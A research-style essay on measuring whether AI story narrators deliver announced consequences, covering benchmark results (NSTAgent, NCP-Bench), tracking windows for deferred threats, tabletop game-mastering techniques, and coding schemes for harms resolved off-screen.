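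The wider results are less clear. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote stories of about 20,000 words, a judge model found 0.53 abandoned plot elements per 10,000 words checked for the full system and 0.84 for the system without the structured record. Removing the record also removed the character descriptions and past events, so the list of requirements may not account for the whole difference. With GPT-5.6 Luna at 100,000 words, the rates were nearly the same, at 1.90 for NSTAgent and 1.94 for the system with the rewritten summary.

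Long stories also ended with requirements still on the list, on average about one at 10,000 words and about nine at 100,000. These counts don't show what share of the requirements stayed open. Some of the open requirements would never have entered a consequence ledger. One finished novel left six open, including a note that a villain who had drained a widow of her grief would look for more victims. That note would fail the admission test because it doesn't identify the next victim or what would trigger the attack.

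The model that writes each chapter also marks which requirements the chapter has fulfilled, and nothing in the system checks those marks. Wan and Chen describe a horror story in which the model changed Bishop Armitage's name to Bishop Haldane in chapter 4, saved the new name in its record, and kept using it in later chapters. A requirement wrongly marked as resolved could be harder to spot, because its key would disappear from the list. In a separate experiment that trained a small model to use the system, Wan and Chen did score whether each resolution followed a real payoff. A ledger meant for evaluation needs a similar check every time, so someone other than the narrator should keep it and support each change with a quotation.

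### Facts and commitments in NCP-Bench

NSTAgent writes without a player, whereas Ma and colleagues designed NCP-Bench to test narrators during live play, in which the player is also a language model. They started with synopses of 100 films and chose a character in each for the player. For each film, they listed initial facts, major plot steps in order, and *commitments*, which are rules about what must happen in the story. The average film has about 17 facts, 15 plot steps and 12 commitments.

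There are three types of commitment. An *invariant* must stay true for some part of the story, such as the player remaining undercover until someone exposes them. An *ordering* commitment requires one event to come before another. An *achievement* is a goal the story must reach, such as the player obtaining the evidence. Each commitment has one condition that satisfies it and another that violates it.

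After each reply from the narrator, an auditing model works through four steps:

1. It checks whether the reply contradicts an established fact, violates a commitment or ignores what the player tried to do. A second check has to confirm any conflict, and a confirmed conflict ends the run.
2. If there is no conflict, it adds new facts to the list and marks outdated ones.
3. It decides whether the current plot step has happened.
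4. It marks each commitment as pending or satisfied, and leaves doubtful cases pending.

A run also ends if the narrator reaches every achievement, which counts as success, or if the run lasts 100 turns without a conflict, which counts as survival.

Under the rule for achievements, a narrator can pass the conflict check without delivering anything, because the auditor reports a violation only if the goal has become impossible. Suppose the collectors' arrival were on the list as an achievement. On turn 24 they haven't come, but they could come on turn 25, so there is no violation. The same is true on turns 37, 52 and 60, so the commitment could stay pending until the session ends without a conflict being reported.

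NCP-Bench reports the share of commitments satisfied, so a reader can see when a narrator survived but satisfied few of them. But it has no status for commitments that are due, so it can't distinguish a goal that is 36 turns late from one that belongs at the end of the film.

### How narrators performed on NCP-Bench

Ma and colleagues ran six models on all 100 films against a player that tried to cause trouble, for example by rushing ahead in the plot or accusing people without evidence. DeepSeek-V3.2 satisfied the most commitments, averaging 13.42 percent. GPT-5.2, the most consistent narrator, was still free of conflicts after 20 turns in 42 percent of its runs. Of the 600 runs, only 3.5 percent lasted the full 100 turns, and Ma and colleagues say in their summary that the number that avoided conflict and reached every goal is in the single digits.

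The models date from 2024 to early 2026. Newer ones may do better, but a search found no NCP-Bench results for them. *NarrativeWorldBench*, another benchmark from 2026, tested 21 models on audio dramas. The leading closed models scored about 0.8 out of 1 for identifying or producing plot beats, but their scores fell by 0.20 at a length of 200 episodes. This suggests that long stories remain difficult, though the benchmark tests plot structure, not whether narrators keep commitments.

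The 13.42 percent figure does not measure the share of promises that a narrator keeps. Most runs ended early because of a conflict, and Kimi-K2.5 lasted fewer than three turns on average, which left it little time to deliver anything. The total also includes invariants and ordering rules, so even a perfect narrator might score well below 100 percent. When a human narrator played through *Iron Man* and reached every achievement, the auditor marked only 7 of the 12 commitments as satisfied, so the other five must have been rules of those two kinds.

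GPT-5.2 lasted 33 turns on average and completed about 10 percent of the plot steps, while DeepSeek-V3.2 lasted 16 turns but completed about 15 percent. Ma and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 was more conservative and DeepSeek-V3.2 pushed the plot forward more aggressively. This difference matters for softening because a narrator that makes little happen has fewer chances to contradict itself, so a ranking by survival alone would favour it.

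A test with a cooperative player gives clearer evidence because more runs lasted to the end. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini narrate the same films for a player that followed the story willingly. Nineteen of the 100 runs reached the limit without a conflict, compared with three against the hostile player. None of the 19 met every goal. Some may have missed only one, and the player, who couldn't see the goals, may have been partly responsible when a goal required the player to act. Still, these narrators had 100 turns with a cooperative player, and a check that looked only for contradictions would have passed all 19.

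Better memory didn't solve the problem either. Ma and colleagues also tested HiAgent, a system that gives GPT-4o-mini a layered working memory and condenses older material into summaries. The share of runs with a commitment conflict, where the narrator breaks one of the plot's rules, fell from 26 to 4 percent. But the share of commitments it satisfied slipped from 10.03 to 9.14 percent, and the number of runs that met every goal went from two to none. The share of runs in which it failed to respond properly to the player rose from 13 to 38 percent, possibly because the summaries left out details of what the player had done. HiAgent's general memory helped the narrator avoid conflicts, but it didn't include a list of events that were due.

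A small trial with the human narrator shows the same gap between consistency and delivery. In the successful *Iron Man* session, the narrator completed all 13 plot steps in 19 turns. In another session, the narrator tried to last as long as possible and got through all 100 turns without a conflict, but completed only five plot steps and satisfied one of 12 commitments. GPT-5.2 got through 73 turns of the same film and completed one step.

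## Setting the tracking window and telling deferral from pacing

NCP-Bench has no way to mark a goal as overdue. The ledger so far shows that the collectors were due from turn 24, but not the turn after which they count as missing. The *tracking window* sets that turn by defining how long after the due point delivery still counts as on time. It must be long enough for the storyteller to build suspense, but short enough to end before most sessions do.

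### Four ways to measure the wait

An annotator can measure the wait in turns, in scenes, in story time or in chances to deliver the harm.

Turns are the easiest to count, since the ledger already numbers them and two annotators will always get the same total. But they cover unequal amounts of story: a turn may cover a single sword stroke or two weeks in a rented room. If the new moon rises at the start of a rooftop chase that takes eight turns, a five-turn window ends before the chase is over.

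Scenes come closer to how people experience a story. If a scene is a stretch of action in one place with no break in time, the chase is one scene however many turns it takes. But the narrator largely controls when a scene ends, so it can keep the thief talking in one tavern for twenty turns and use up only one scene. Annotators could also disagree about where each scene begins.

Measuring the window in story time works well when the story gives a date. If collectors are due at the new moon and arrive two nights later, they are two nights late, and annotators don't need to count turns. But narrators are often vague about dates, and story time can pass very fast or hardly at all. If a player writes "I sleep for a month", a two-week window runs out in one turn, and the narrator has only one chance to interrupt. A narrator can also spread one evening over thirty turns without ever being late.

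A *delivery opportunity* is a turn after the due point in which the harm could have happened. In the 60-turn session, the watch holds the thief in a cell from turn 31 to turn 33. Varga's men might have bribed a jailer, but it seems fairer to the narrator not to count those three turns. That leaves 33 opportunities in the 36 turns after the due point.

This last measure is the best one for detecting softening, because it counts how often the narrator passed up a chance to impose the harm. It also depends most on judgement, so every turn should count as an opportunity unless the annotator can quote a passage that shows an obstacle. As with new entries, the annotator should decide before seeing the next turn. The ledger keeps the plain turn numbers, so anyone who distrusts these decisions can recalculate the wait from the numbers alone.

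### Starting the count at the due point

The fence gives his warning on turn 18, and the new moon falls on turn 24. A five-turn window that started with the warning would end on turn 23, before the collectors were due. Counting from the warning would penalise narrators for giving players plenty of notice, which is usually good for the game because players have time to prepare.

Conditional announcements make the problem worse. Suppose the wardens threaten on turn 12 to brand the thief if the thief enters the Salt Quarter, which first happens on turn 50. A tracking window that began on turn 12 would have ended long before the wardens had any reason to act.

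When an announcement is undated, the trigger that the annotator writes down on opening the entry may never occur, because the narrator may not arrange it. If the infected leg becomes due at the thief's next visit to a surgeon, and the city turns out to have no surgeon, the entry could stay pending forever. The annotator should therefore also write down a backstop, such as the third day without a visit. The due point is whichever comes first.

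Some announcements don't suggest when to stop waiting for the consequence. "Varga always collects", said about the stolen strongbox, could mean within days or years. The annotator can then use the first turn on which Varga's men could reach the thief as the due point, and allow twice the usual window. The doubling is arbitrary. The annotator should mark these entries so that an analyst can check whether the results hold up without them.

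### What a short window costs

The only published figures we found that bear on window length come from Yun and colleagues, who counted the sentences between setup and payoff in each of their 629 pairs. The median distance was 13 sentences, and a minority of very late payoffs raised the average to 20.9. Applying windows of different lengths to these pairs shows how many each window would wrongly mark as abandoned.

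| Window, counted from the setup | Share of setups still unpaid when it ends | Approximate number of the 629 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 sentences | Half | 315 |
| 29 sentences | A quarter | 157 |
| 45 sentences | A tenth | 63 |
| 230 sentences | None | 0 |

All of these setups paid off, so every mark would be a mistake. Extending the window from 13 sentences to 45 removes about four fifths of the mistakes. Removing the rest takes a window five times as long as the 45-sentence one.

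These distances can't properly be converted into turns, because they count sentences in book summaries, where one sentence may cover a whole chapter, while a narrator can spend a dozen sentences on a single room. They also start at the setup rather than the trigger, so they include time when nothing was due. Yun and colleagues excluded payoffs that came almost immediately, which makes the typical distance longer.

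To choose a window, an analyst needs to know how many late consequences it would wrongly mark as dropped and how many dropped threats it would correctly identify. The collection includes only setups whose consequences eventually arrive, so these figures are relevant only to the first number.

Sessions run by experienced human Game Masters would be a better guide. Researchers could count the opportunities between each consequence's due point and its delivery to see how long a wait is normal. A search found no such data. The window lengths below, from 5 to 40 opportunities, are starting values for a pilot study and are not yet based on evidence.

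### How Game Masters space out harm

People who run games at a table also have to decide how long to hold a threat over the players. *Apocalypse World*, a tabletop game by Vincent and Meguey Baker, gives its Game Master, or MC, a list of "moves" to choose from. The Daily Apocalypse's *50. MC Moves* (2017), part of Jason D'Angelo's commentary on the game's second edition, lists 14 basic moves, including capturing someone, taking away their stuff and inflicting harm. Two others, "announce off-screen badness" and "announce future badness", are warnings. D'Angelo calls the second the most common move of all. After every move, the MC asks the players what they do.

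The rules usually limit the MC to moves that set up later ones, unless a player's character gives the MC an opportunity. The Daily Apocalypse quotes the rulebook's description of a typical move as "a start to the action, not its conclusion".

John Harper distinguishes setting up harm from imposing it in *Apocalypse World: Guide to Hard Moves* (2011). In a regular move, which many players call a soft move, the MC describes what is happening but stops before the effect. For example, a man swings a chainsaw at the character's head, and the player gets to react. In a hard move, the chainsaw cuts into the character's face. Both moves must follow from the story so far, but only the hard one is irrevocable.

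Harper separates hardness from severity. A woman who slams a door in the character's face and locks it has made good on a threat, even if it was small. When a player's roll fails, he warns MCs against inventing new trouble, such as ninjas who drop from the ceiling with poison knives. He advises them to look back at what they had already threatened and carry that out.

An annotator can treat substitutes the same way. If the narrator never sends the collectors but lets a fire destroy the thief's room, the thief has suffered, but the collectors are still due. In the game, a failed roll ends the wait because the MC is then supposed to follow through. Many language-model narrators work without dice and have no equivalent trigger, so they can keep setting up threats for as long as the player keeps reacting to them.

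Not everyone accepts a firm division between hard and soft moves. According to The Daily Apocalypse, the Bakers chose not to define hardness in the second edition. *Apocalypse World does not have hard and soft moves* (2025) notes that the rulebook itself gives "Announce future badness" as an example of a hard move.

A passage can bring a threat closer even if it contains only a warning. If a stranger tells the thief that the guards at every gate now have a portrait to check faces against, nobody has touched the thief, but walking out of the city has become much harder. The annotator therefore has to look at what the passage changed.

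In *Blades in the Dark*, a game about a crew of criminals, the Game Master shows players how close a danger is with a *progress clock*, a circle divided into segments. The Game Master fills in segments as the danger grows, and it arrives when the circle is full. Evil Hat's *blades core playsheets* (2022), summary sheets from the game's publisher, describe filling in a segment, or ticking the clock, as a "softer" consequence than harm. In their example, a player rolls badly while sneaking past guards, and one guard looks up at the rooftop and asks whether the others heard something. The Game Master ticks the Alert clock and asks whether the player wants to keep going.

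The crew gets away with that mistake but has less room for error from then on. A clock also has a fixed size, and in *Constellation of Complications*, a forum discussion of the game, one Game Master mentions four, six and eight segments as the common choices. The same post quotes the rulebook's advice to show players a threat that is about to hit, ask what they do, and then follow through.

Clocks work at different scales. Indie Game Reading Club, a blog about tabletop games, describes them as a tool for pacing a whole campaign in *Apocalypse World*, while *Blades in the Dark* also uses them within a single job. A clock's segments can also cover unequal amounts of time. According to Sly Flourish's *fronts in dnd*, the first three segments of an *Apocalypse World* clock stand for fifteen minutes each and the last three for five minutes each, which conveys urgency as the end approaches.

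*Dungeon World* (2012), a fantasy game adapted from the *Apocalypse World* rules, uses a written list to track dangers. Roll20's *Fronts*, which reproduces the relevant chapter, tells the Game Master to give each danger an "impending doom" and a few "grim portents", events that will lead to the doom if nobody intervenes. In an example about an ancient gate, a first trumpet sounds, then a second, and then the gate opens. The Game Master checks off each portent as it happens, and the doom sets in once all are checked off. The rules suggest one to three portents for a danger that lasts a few sessions, and three to five for one that lies behind a whole campaign.

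### Signs that a threat is getting closer

An annotator usually can't see a clock or a list of portents, and a narrator may not have one. The evidence has to come from the story itself. Adapting these techniques gives four kinds of change that show progress:

- The threat is nearer in place or time. The thief sees the collectors' fires on the far bank of the river.
- An obstacle has gone. In one of the examples in *Dungeon World*, orcs destroy a city only after peace talks fail.
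- The bearer has lost a protector or a way out. The guards at the gates have the thief's portrait.
- Someone has already paid part of the price. The collectors find the fence and break his fingers.

The change must be new and must last. If the thief walks out past those guards six turns later and nobody looks up, the annotator should go back and remove the portrait from the list of steps. Annotators can check a passage by imagining the story without it. Without the broken fingers, the thief would still have a friend who can sell the silver, but removing the mutter in the market would not change the thief's position.

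Readers can easily mistake progress toward a payoff for the payoff itself. Yun and colleagues had models read summaries one sentence at a time and mark when a payoff occurred. GPT-4.1-mini, prompted with a plain description of the unresolved setup, marked the payoff too early in 235 cases and too late in 17. Marking a payoff too early was also the most common kind of error in their analysis, often because a model had treated an intention or a preparation as the event itself. A tired human reader could make the same mistake when Varga's men saddle their horses.

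The short lists in *Dungeon World* also suggest a limit on how many preparatory steps should count. Under the rule proposed here, at most three steps can extend the window for a threat to one person, and at most five for a threat to a whole town. The annotator still records any further steps, but without extending the window.

### The decision test

After each turn on which an announced harm does not arrive, the annotator answers five questions and records the result in a separate field, because the entry's status may stay "due" throughout.

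1. **Has the due point passed?** If it hasn't, there is no delay to judge.
2. **Was delivery possible?** The annotator adds one to the count for each turn after the due point in which the harm could have happened.
3. **Has the threat moved closer, or has someone only restated it?** A new and lasting step sets the count back to zero, up to the limit on steps. A restatement leaves the count as it was.
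4. **Who supplied the reason for the delay?** An adequate reason pauses the count for as long as it holds.
5. **Has the window ended?** Below the limit, the verdict is "paced" if the threat has moved closer and "deferred" if it hasn't. At the limit, it is "indefinitely deferred".

The order matters because an annotator who started with the length of the wait might fault the story for delaying a threat that wasn't due yet, or one that the player had cleverly held off.

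Question 4 needs the most judgement. A delay caused by the player always pauses the count. If the thief barricades the door or leaves the city, a narrator that let the collectors reach the thief immediately would be ignoring the player's action. The pause ends when the barricade would plausibly have given way.

A reason that comes from the narrator has to meet a higher standard. It must appear during the delay, and it must prevent the delayed harm. The flood that carried off the bridge qualifies. Only the first such reason pauses the count, so that a narrator can't keep supplying excuses. If a fever among the collectors and then a public holiday follow the flood, the count keeps running through both.

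An explanation that comes afterwards doesn't pause the tracking window either. If a character mentions on turn 52 that the collectors had been away at a wedding, the player has already spent 28 turns with their absence unexplained.

Sometimes the narrator and the player settle the matter outside the story. *Constellation of Complications* quotes a principle from *Blades in the Dark* that allows a group to rewind and reconsider events. If the narrator corrects a mistaken date for the new moon and the player accepts the correction, the annotator can treat that as an adequate reason for the change. The old date stays in the ledger, as with any changed date.

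### The collectors, the raven and a siege

For Varga's collectors, the count of opportunities starts after turn 24 and skips the three turns in the cell. The repeated warnings change nothing for the thief, so they don't reset the count. Nobody gives a reason for the delay. With a window of ten opportunities, the verdict becomes "indefinitely deferred" on turn 37.

A few changes to the same session would make it well paced. On turn 29 the collectors break the fence's fingers, on turn 37 they bribe the landlady for a key, and on turn 45 they come through the door. Each step restarts the count, and no gap between steps reaches ten opportunities. If the collectors had arrived on turn 45 without the two earlier steps, they would have been 18 opportunities late.

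The first question does not apply to the raven at the window on turn 21, because the text does not connect it with a harm, a victim or a trigger. It therefore has no due point and cannot be late. If the narrator had established earlier that a raven on the sill means a death in the house within seven days, the raven would signal a harm with a deadline, and the annotator would open an entry as soon as it landed.

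The siege comes from another invented session, in which the player commands a walled town. On turn 10, the narrator says the army outside will storm the walls at midsummer unless the town surrenders. On turn 18, the player leads a night raid and burns the army's ladders. Midsummer falls on turn 20, but the army can't get over the walls until new ladders arrive on turn 27, so the due point is turn 27.

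The army doesn't attack for another thirty turns, until turn 57. Before then, miners bring down the outer wall on turn 34, the besiegers foul the main well on turn 42, and a captain deserts with forty soldiers on turn 50. Every turn after the due point is an opportunity, so an annotator who only counted turns would find the siege almost as overdue as the collectors. But at each stage the town loses something it can't easily replace, and the stages are never more than eight turns apart.

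| Window, in opportunities | Varga's collectors | The siege |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Indefinitely deferred on turn 29 | Indefinitely deferred on turn 32, then delivered late |
| 10 | Indefinitely deferred on turn 37 | Paced, then delivered |
| 20 | Indefinitely deferred on turn 47 | Paced, then delivered |
| 40 | Window still open when the session ends | Paced, then delivered |

With a window of five opportunities, the siege wrongly fails the test because the outer wall falls two turns too late to restart the count. With a window of forty, the test can't classify the collectors case, which is recorded as censored. Windows of ten and twenty give the correct result in both cases, but two invented examples can't establish that those lengths would work in general.

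If the narrator had spent those thirty turns of the siege describing only drums, watchfires and smoke, while the town kept its wall, water and soldiers, the annotator would reach the same verdict as for the collectors.

### Suspense and the case against deadlines

Some writers and Game Masters will object to any deadline. Good fiction often leaves a thread unresolved, as Carroll accepted, and a reader who knows that every threat will arrive within ten opportunities has little to fear. In Roll20's text of the *Dungeon World* rules, the Game Master can move an unresolved danger to the campaign's longer list and bring it back later as something bigger. An annotator who stopped reading too early would record that danger as a dropped threat.

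Models that write alone already tend to settle tensions early, and their stories differ most from *New Yorker* stories near the end. In the last fifth of a story, Sui and colleagues found an average tension of 0.607 for *New Yorker* stories and 0.215 for stories by leading models. If a developer trains a narrator to deliver consequences by a short deadline, it might deliver every harm promptly and leave players with nothing to dread.

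Part of the objection doesn't apply, because the ledger only records announced harms that have a victim and a trigger. In one of the *New Yorker* stories, John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", a married man walks a woman home through the snow and goes up to see her apartment. The tension stays high through an ambiguous ending, but nobody has announced a harm of that kind, so there would be no ledger entry and no deadline to miss. The rule about steps also protects slow stories such as the siege, as long as something keeps changing.

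Some cases remain unclear because the narrator may have a good artistic reason for announcing a definite harm and not delivering it within the tracking window. Suppose the collectors never come, but the thief starts sleeping in a chair facing the door, sells the silver at a loss to be rid of it, and drives away a friend by accusing him of spying for Varga. The narrator may be telling a story about what fear does to people, or it may have left the player to invent all the consequences.

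For such cases, the annotator can use the verdict "undetermined". This verdict requires a sentence on what would have settled the question and at least one quotation that points toward a purpose. A feeling that the story is literary isn't enough, because annotators could then use the verdict for any threat they found hard to judge. The verdict also applies if the text leaves it unclear whether delivery was possible. An analyst can calculate the results both with these entries counted as failures and with them left out.

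Analysts should also report results at several window lengths, fixed before anyone looks at the sessions. If one narrator has far more indefinite deferrals than another at 5, 10 and 20 opportunities, the choice of window can't explain the difference. If the gap appears at 5 but disappears at 20, the first narrator may simply be slower, and reporting only the five-opportunity figure could mistake slow pacing for softening.

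These measures don't fully answer the objection. A player may enjoy a threat that hangs over a whole session and is never carried out, but the test would still call it indefinitely deferred if nothing in the text pointed to a purpose. That label concerns whether the story imposed an announced consequence, so it shouldn't be used to score the story's quality. Human Game Masters hold back too. In *Constellation of Complications*, one player suspects another group's Game Master of "softballing", partly because that group's players feel sure of recovering their impounded ship. This is only one anecdote, but it is another reason to compare models with human sessions rather than with an ideal in which every consequence arrives on time.

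### Whether the 100-Endings measure could help

Sui and colleagues measure tension with *100-Endings*, the share of 100 predicted endings that do not match the real one. An annotator might be able to use this measure instead of deadlines to separate a threat that still holds the reader in suspense from one that no longer does.

If applied directly to a session, though, the tension measure would give a higher score for dropping a threat, which is the failure the ledger is meant to catch. Suppose that on turn 30 a model writes 100 endings, and in 80 of them the main event is that the collectors arrive and take the silver. If the collectors never come, those 80 endings fail to match, and the tension is at least 0.80. If they come on turn 35 and take the silver, the same 80 endings match, and the tension is at most 0.20.

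The method also needs a finished story, so annotators could not use it to judge a delay during play. Many sessions have no real ending to compare with because the player simply stops. The method also gives one figure for the whole plot at each point, while an annotator may be following a dozen threats at once.

Sui and colleagues don't claim that their method measures tension completely. They call unpredictability necessary but not sufficient, since an incoherent story is unpredictable too. In a small check against human readers, five expert annotators rated six generated stories, and their average ratings put 11 of the 15 pairs in the same order as the method did. The judge model agreed with the human majority 68.3 percent of the time on whether a predicted ending matched the real one. This is close to the 70.5 percent agreement between two humans, which shows that people also often disagree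 about what counts as a match.

The shape of the curve may be more useful than its average. Lyudmila Petrushevskaya's "Poor Girl" averages a very high 0.925, but its curve is almost flat. Joy Williams's "The Fellow" averages only 0.403, and its curve repeatedly reverses sharply as each small revelation makes the ending briefly guessable before another twist. For an annotator, too, the interesting question is whether a particular passage changed what a reader should expect.

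A narrower forecast could address that question without a finished story. After each turn, a model would generate 100 continuations of the session, each ten turns long, and a judge would count those in which the collectors arrive. If the count rises from 40 to 70 after the collectors break the fence's fingers, the threat has probably moved closer. The stranger's mutter in the market has probably only restated the threat if the count stays at 40 afterward.

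Nobody appears to have tested this version. The forecasting model would have to generate the player's actions as well as the narrator's, and it might share the narrator's tendency to avoid imposing harm. If so, it would rarely predict that the collectors arrive, however close they were. Following one entry through a 60-turn session would also take about 6,000 continuations. For now, this version would be best used on a small sample of disputed passages, where a forecast that contradicts the annotator's answer to question 3 is a reason to reread the passage.

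## Coding consequences that are resolved off-screen

To use the tracking window, an annotator must be able to tell when a harm has arrived. This is easy when the narrator shows it, as when the collectors come through the door. It is harder when the narrator resolves the harm off-screen, because the annotator has to work out from indirect evidence whether it happened, how bad it was and who was responsible. In the 60-turn session, for example, the thief's brother was due to hang on turn 40, but the player learned what happened only from a letter on turn 44.

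Suppose the narrator says that the watch will flog a ferryman at dawn for hiding the thief. The story could then continue in five ways without showing the flogging:

- The narrator delivers the harm and reports it. At noon the ferryman's daughter says that he took forty lashes and can't lift an oar.
- The narrator skips the harm with a jump in time. The next reply begins a week later in another town, and nobody mentions the ferryman.
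- A third party cancels the harm. The daughter says that the captain of the watch was away and his deputy let her father go.
- The narrator implies the harm but never confirms it. The thief finds the ferryman's boat adrift with blood on the oars, and never learns more.
- The narrator rewrites the announcement as if nobody had made it. The ferryman rows up the next day and says that the watch never threatened him.

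### Scene, summary and ellipsis

An "off-screen" event could be one that happens in another place, happens between two turns, or is told in very few words. In *Narrative Discourse*, the French literary theorist Gérard Genette offers a way to define the term by how the text treats the event. He compares *story time* (ST), how long something takes for the characters, with *narrative time* (NT), a conventional measure of how long the telling takes. *Time*, an entry in a handbook of narratology, reports the critic Müller's view that measuring the telling in minutes is basically the same as measuring it in printed pages, so an annotator can use the amount of text. Genette finds four basic relations between the two times.

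| Movement | Relation | The brother's hanging told this way |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | NT = ST | The thief stands in the crowd as the hangman works, and can shout, bribe someone or look away |
| Summary | NT < ST | "They hanged your brother on market day." |
| Ellipsis | NT = 0 while ST passes | The narrator jumps from the eve of market day to the following week |
| Pause | ST = 0 while NT passes | The narrator describes the gallows for a whole reply and nothing happens |

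A harm can't be settled during a pause, because no time passes in the story. The ledger's visibility codes come from the other three: *scene*, *report* and *gap*. A consequence is off-screen if it is coded *report* or *gap*.

The codes depart from Genette in one respect. He measures speed, and a witness who describes a hanging moment by moment may take as long as the hanging did. The annotator still codes the hanging as a report, even if the conversation with the witness is a scene, because the hanging is over and the player can no longer affect it.

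Genette also distinguishes several kinds of ellipsis, and the differences affect what an annotator can conclude. In an explicit ellipsis, the narrator states that time has passed, as in "two years later". In an implicit one, the reader has to notice the missing time. Sometimes the narrator also describes the skipped time. Fielding, for example, skips twelve years of Tom Jones's life and says that nothing worth recording happened in them. If the narrator of the thief's session writes only "a week later", the annotator can't tell whether the watch flogged the ferryman. Writing "after a quiet week in which the watch troubled nobody" rules out a flogging, so the annotator can mark the threat as withdrawn.

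A narrator can also leave out an event without skipping any time. Genette calls this *paralipsis*, a sideways omission. *Narrative Time*, an introduction to the same concepts, notes that a story can disguise a gap by switching to another line of action. If the narrator spends market day on a smuggling run, hour by hour, the story covers the whole day but omits what happens at the gallows. Annotators who looked only for jumps in time would miss this omission.

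According to Genette, novels before Proust almost always gave scenes to the dramatic events and summaries to the rest. A narrator that plays out a quarrel over a ferry fare and covers a flogging in one line reverses that practice. But Genette allows for exceptions, such as Balzac's summary of the legal battles against the inventor David Séchard, which may be the most dramatic passage in that part of the novel. Summarizing a harm therefore doesn't by itself soften it.

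### The messenger speech

Greek tragedy has the best-known examples of terrible harm that the audience doesn't see. *Showing vs. telling* (2010), a chapter on offstage space in the theatre, explains that the tragedians typically had a messenger hurry on stage afterwards to describe violence and death, such as Pentheus being torn apart. The publisher's description of Barrett's *Staged Narrative* (2002), a study of these messengers, adds the deaths of Jocasta and Hippolytus and the blinding of Oedipus.

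These harms are just as severe when a messenger reports them. After the report, Oedipus comes back on stage blind. In Sophocles' later play *Oedipus at Colonus*, he is still blind and depends on his daughter to lead him. An annotator would code the blinding both as delivered in full and as a report.

*Technical Innovations*, a teaching page on Greek theatre, describes the *ekkyklema*, or death cart, which revealed to the audience that someone had died offstage. A narrator also reveals an off-screen death when the thief walks under the city gate and sees the brother's body hanging there. The hanging took place in a gap, but the annotator marks it as delivered because the body confirms it. Blood on the oars is much weaker evidence of what happened in a gap.

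Messengers can be wrong, however. A review of *Staged Narrative* summarises Barrett's argument that audiences tend to trust messengers more than other characters, partly because messengers claim to have seen what they describe. Sophocles exploits this trust in *Electra*, where a messenger gives a detailed but entirely false account of Orestes dying in a chariot race. The reviewer also notes that some messengers didn't see the crucial event. The guard in *Antigone* makes clear that he saw traces of a burial but not the burial itself, and the messenger in *Oedipus at Colonus* can't say what finally happened to Oedipus.

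An annotator can therefore judge a report by the same standard as a character's warning, counting it as delivery only if it describes the harm. The daughter's report counts if she washed her father's back, but the entry stays due if she only heard that the watch had taken someone to the post. If a later turn shows that a report was false, the annotator corrects the record. In tabletop play, off-screen news may not resolve a consequence at all, since the *Apocalypse World* move "announce off-screen badness" is a warning.

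### Separate codes for outcome, visibility, cause and persistence

A single label such as "resolved off-screen" would put the ferryman with forty lashes in the same category as the one the deputy released. The scheme proposed here records four things separately:

- Outcome: delivered, weakened or cancelled. The annotator leaves it blank if the text doesn't settle the matter.
- Visibility: scene, report or gap.
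- Cause: the player, another character, chance, or nobody the text identifies.
- Persistence: whether later turns treat the loss as real.

The annotator also marks the cause "prepared" if the text introduced it before the due point. For example, a deputy who frees the ferryman is a prepared cause if he has already defied his captain over a flogging, but not if he first appears in the sentence where he frees the ferryman.

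| What the player learns | Outcome | Visibility | Cause | Ledger status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He took forty lashes | Delivered | Report | Another character (the watch) | Delivered |
| Nothing, because a week has passed | Blank | Gap | Nobody identified | Due |
| The deputy let him go | Cancelled | Report | Another character, unprepared | Withdrawn by the narrator |
| There is blood on the oars | Blank, with a note that the text implies harm | Gap | Nobody identified | Due |
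| The watch never threatened him | Cancelled | Gap | Nobody identified | Withdrawn by the narrator |

The blanks matter because a narrator could get credit for every harm it skipped if annotators filled them by assumption. After a jump of a week, for example, an annotator might easily assume that the flogging took place as planned. *Narrative Time* distinguishes provisional gaps from permanent ones, but during play nobody can tell which kind a gap will turn out to be. The entry therefore stays due, and the tracking window keeps running. If the window ends and the blood on the oars is still the only evidence, the verdict is "undetermined".

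The last row, the rewritten announcement, is a known failure of language models. Ma and colleagues call it "forcibly changing reality". In one of their examples, the player identifies a suspect, and the narrator then claims that the suspect was never at the scene. This takes away the player's achievement, so models don't rewrite the past only in the player's favor.

A legitimate twist can look like the narrator withdrawing a threat. Yun and colleagues' criteria allow a payoff to reinterpret its setup. Suppose the fence confesses on turn 40 that he invented the collectors to frighten the thief into selling the silver cheaply. His warning remains part of the story but takes on a new meaning. If the narrator had already shown him bargaining unusually hard, the annotator marks the cause as prepared. If nothing earlier supports the confession, it has ended the threat without any preparation. The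 annotator codes both versions as withdrawn by the narrator, but the mark lets an analyst recalculate the results without the prepared ones.

### The persistence test

A narrator can report a death in one sentence and then carry on as if the person were alive. To test whether a reported harm affected the story, the annotator checks later turns where it should matter. A dead ally shouldn't answer when the thief calls for help. If the thief owes Varga two hundred crowns, the debt should make it harder for the thief to buy a horse.

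*Reconstructing Persistent Worlds from Narratives for Narrative-Grounded Interactive Experiences* (2026) explains why interactive stories need this kind of continuity. A novel can leave much of its world unspecified, but an interactive story has to track where things are and what has changed, because this determines what the player can do next. An opened door may have to stay open, and an object the player picked up may have to remain in the inventory.

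The annotator assigns one of four codes:

| Code | What later turns contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | The loss limits what happens | The horse dealer has heard about the debt and wants cash |
| Fades | The loss matters at first, then stops mattering without a reason | The dealer refuses credit on turn 46, but nobody mentions the debt after turn 50 and the thief spends freely |
| Reversed | The narrator contradicts the loss | The dead ally walks into the tavern |
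| Untested | No later turn gives the loss a chance to matter | The session ends two turns after the report |

If the narrator ignores a reported loss on every turn where it should matter, the annotator changes the entry's status to "withdrawn by the narrator", just as when the narrator openly undoes a harm. A loss can also end for a legitimate reason. The thief may pay off the debt, and a broken arm should heal if enough time passes.

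Harms in scenes need the same test, but the test matters more for reports and gaps. When the collectors take the silver in front of the thief, the player has at least had to face them. When a letter reports the harm, nearly all of its effect on the player comes from what happens afterwards.

A narrator may fail the test simply because it loses track of things. *PAYADOR* (2025) presents a system for keeping an interactive story consistent. It describes the *world-update problem* of working out the new state of the world from its old state and the player's actions. It also cites research from 2023 in which language models acting as Game Masters struggled to keep a coherent world after some changes. In Ma and colleagues' tests of newer models, 40 to 68 percent of runs against a hostile player contained a conflict with an established fact, depending on the model. With a cooperative player, GPT-4o-mini's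 figure fell only from 60 to 56 percent.

These errors don't always favour the player. In a story based on *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*, the narrator established that a raft was fully inflated, then described it as deflated without explaining the change. To separate forgetting from softening, the annotator can apply the persistence test to gains as well. If the thief's new sword persists while the debts keep vanishing, forgetting is a poor explanation.

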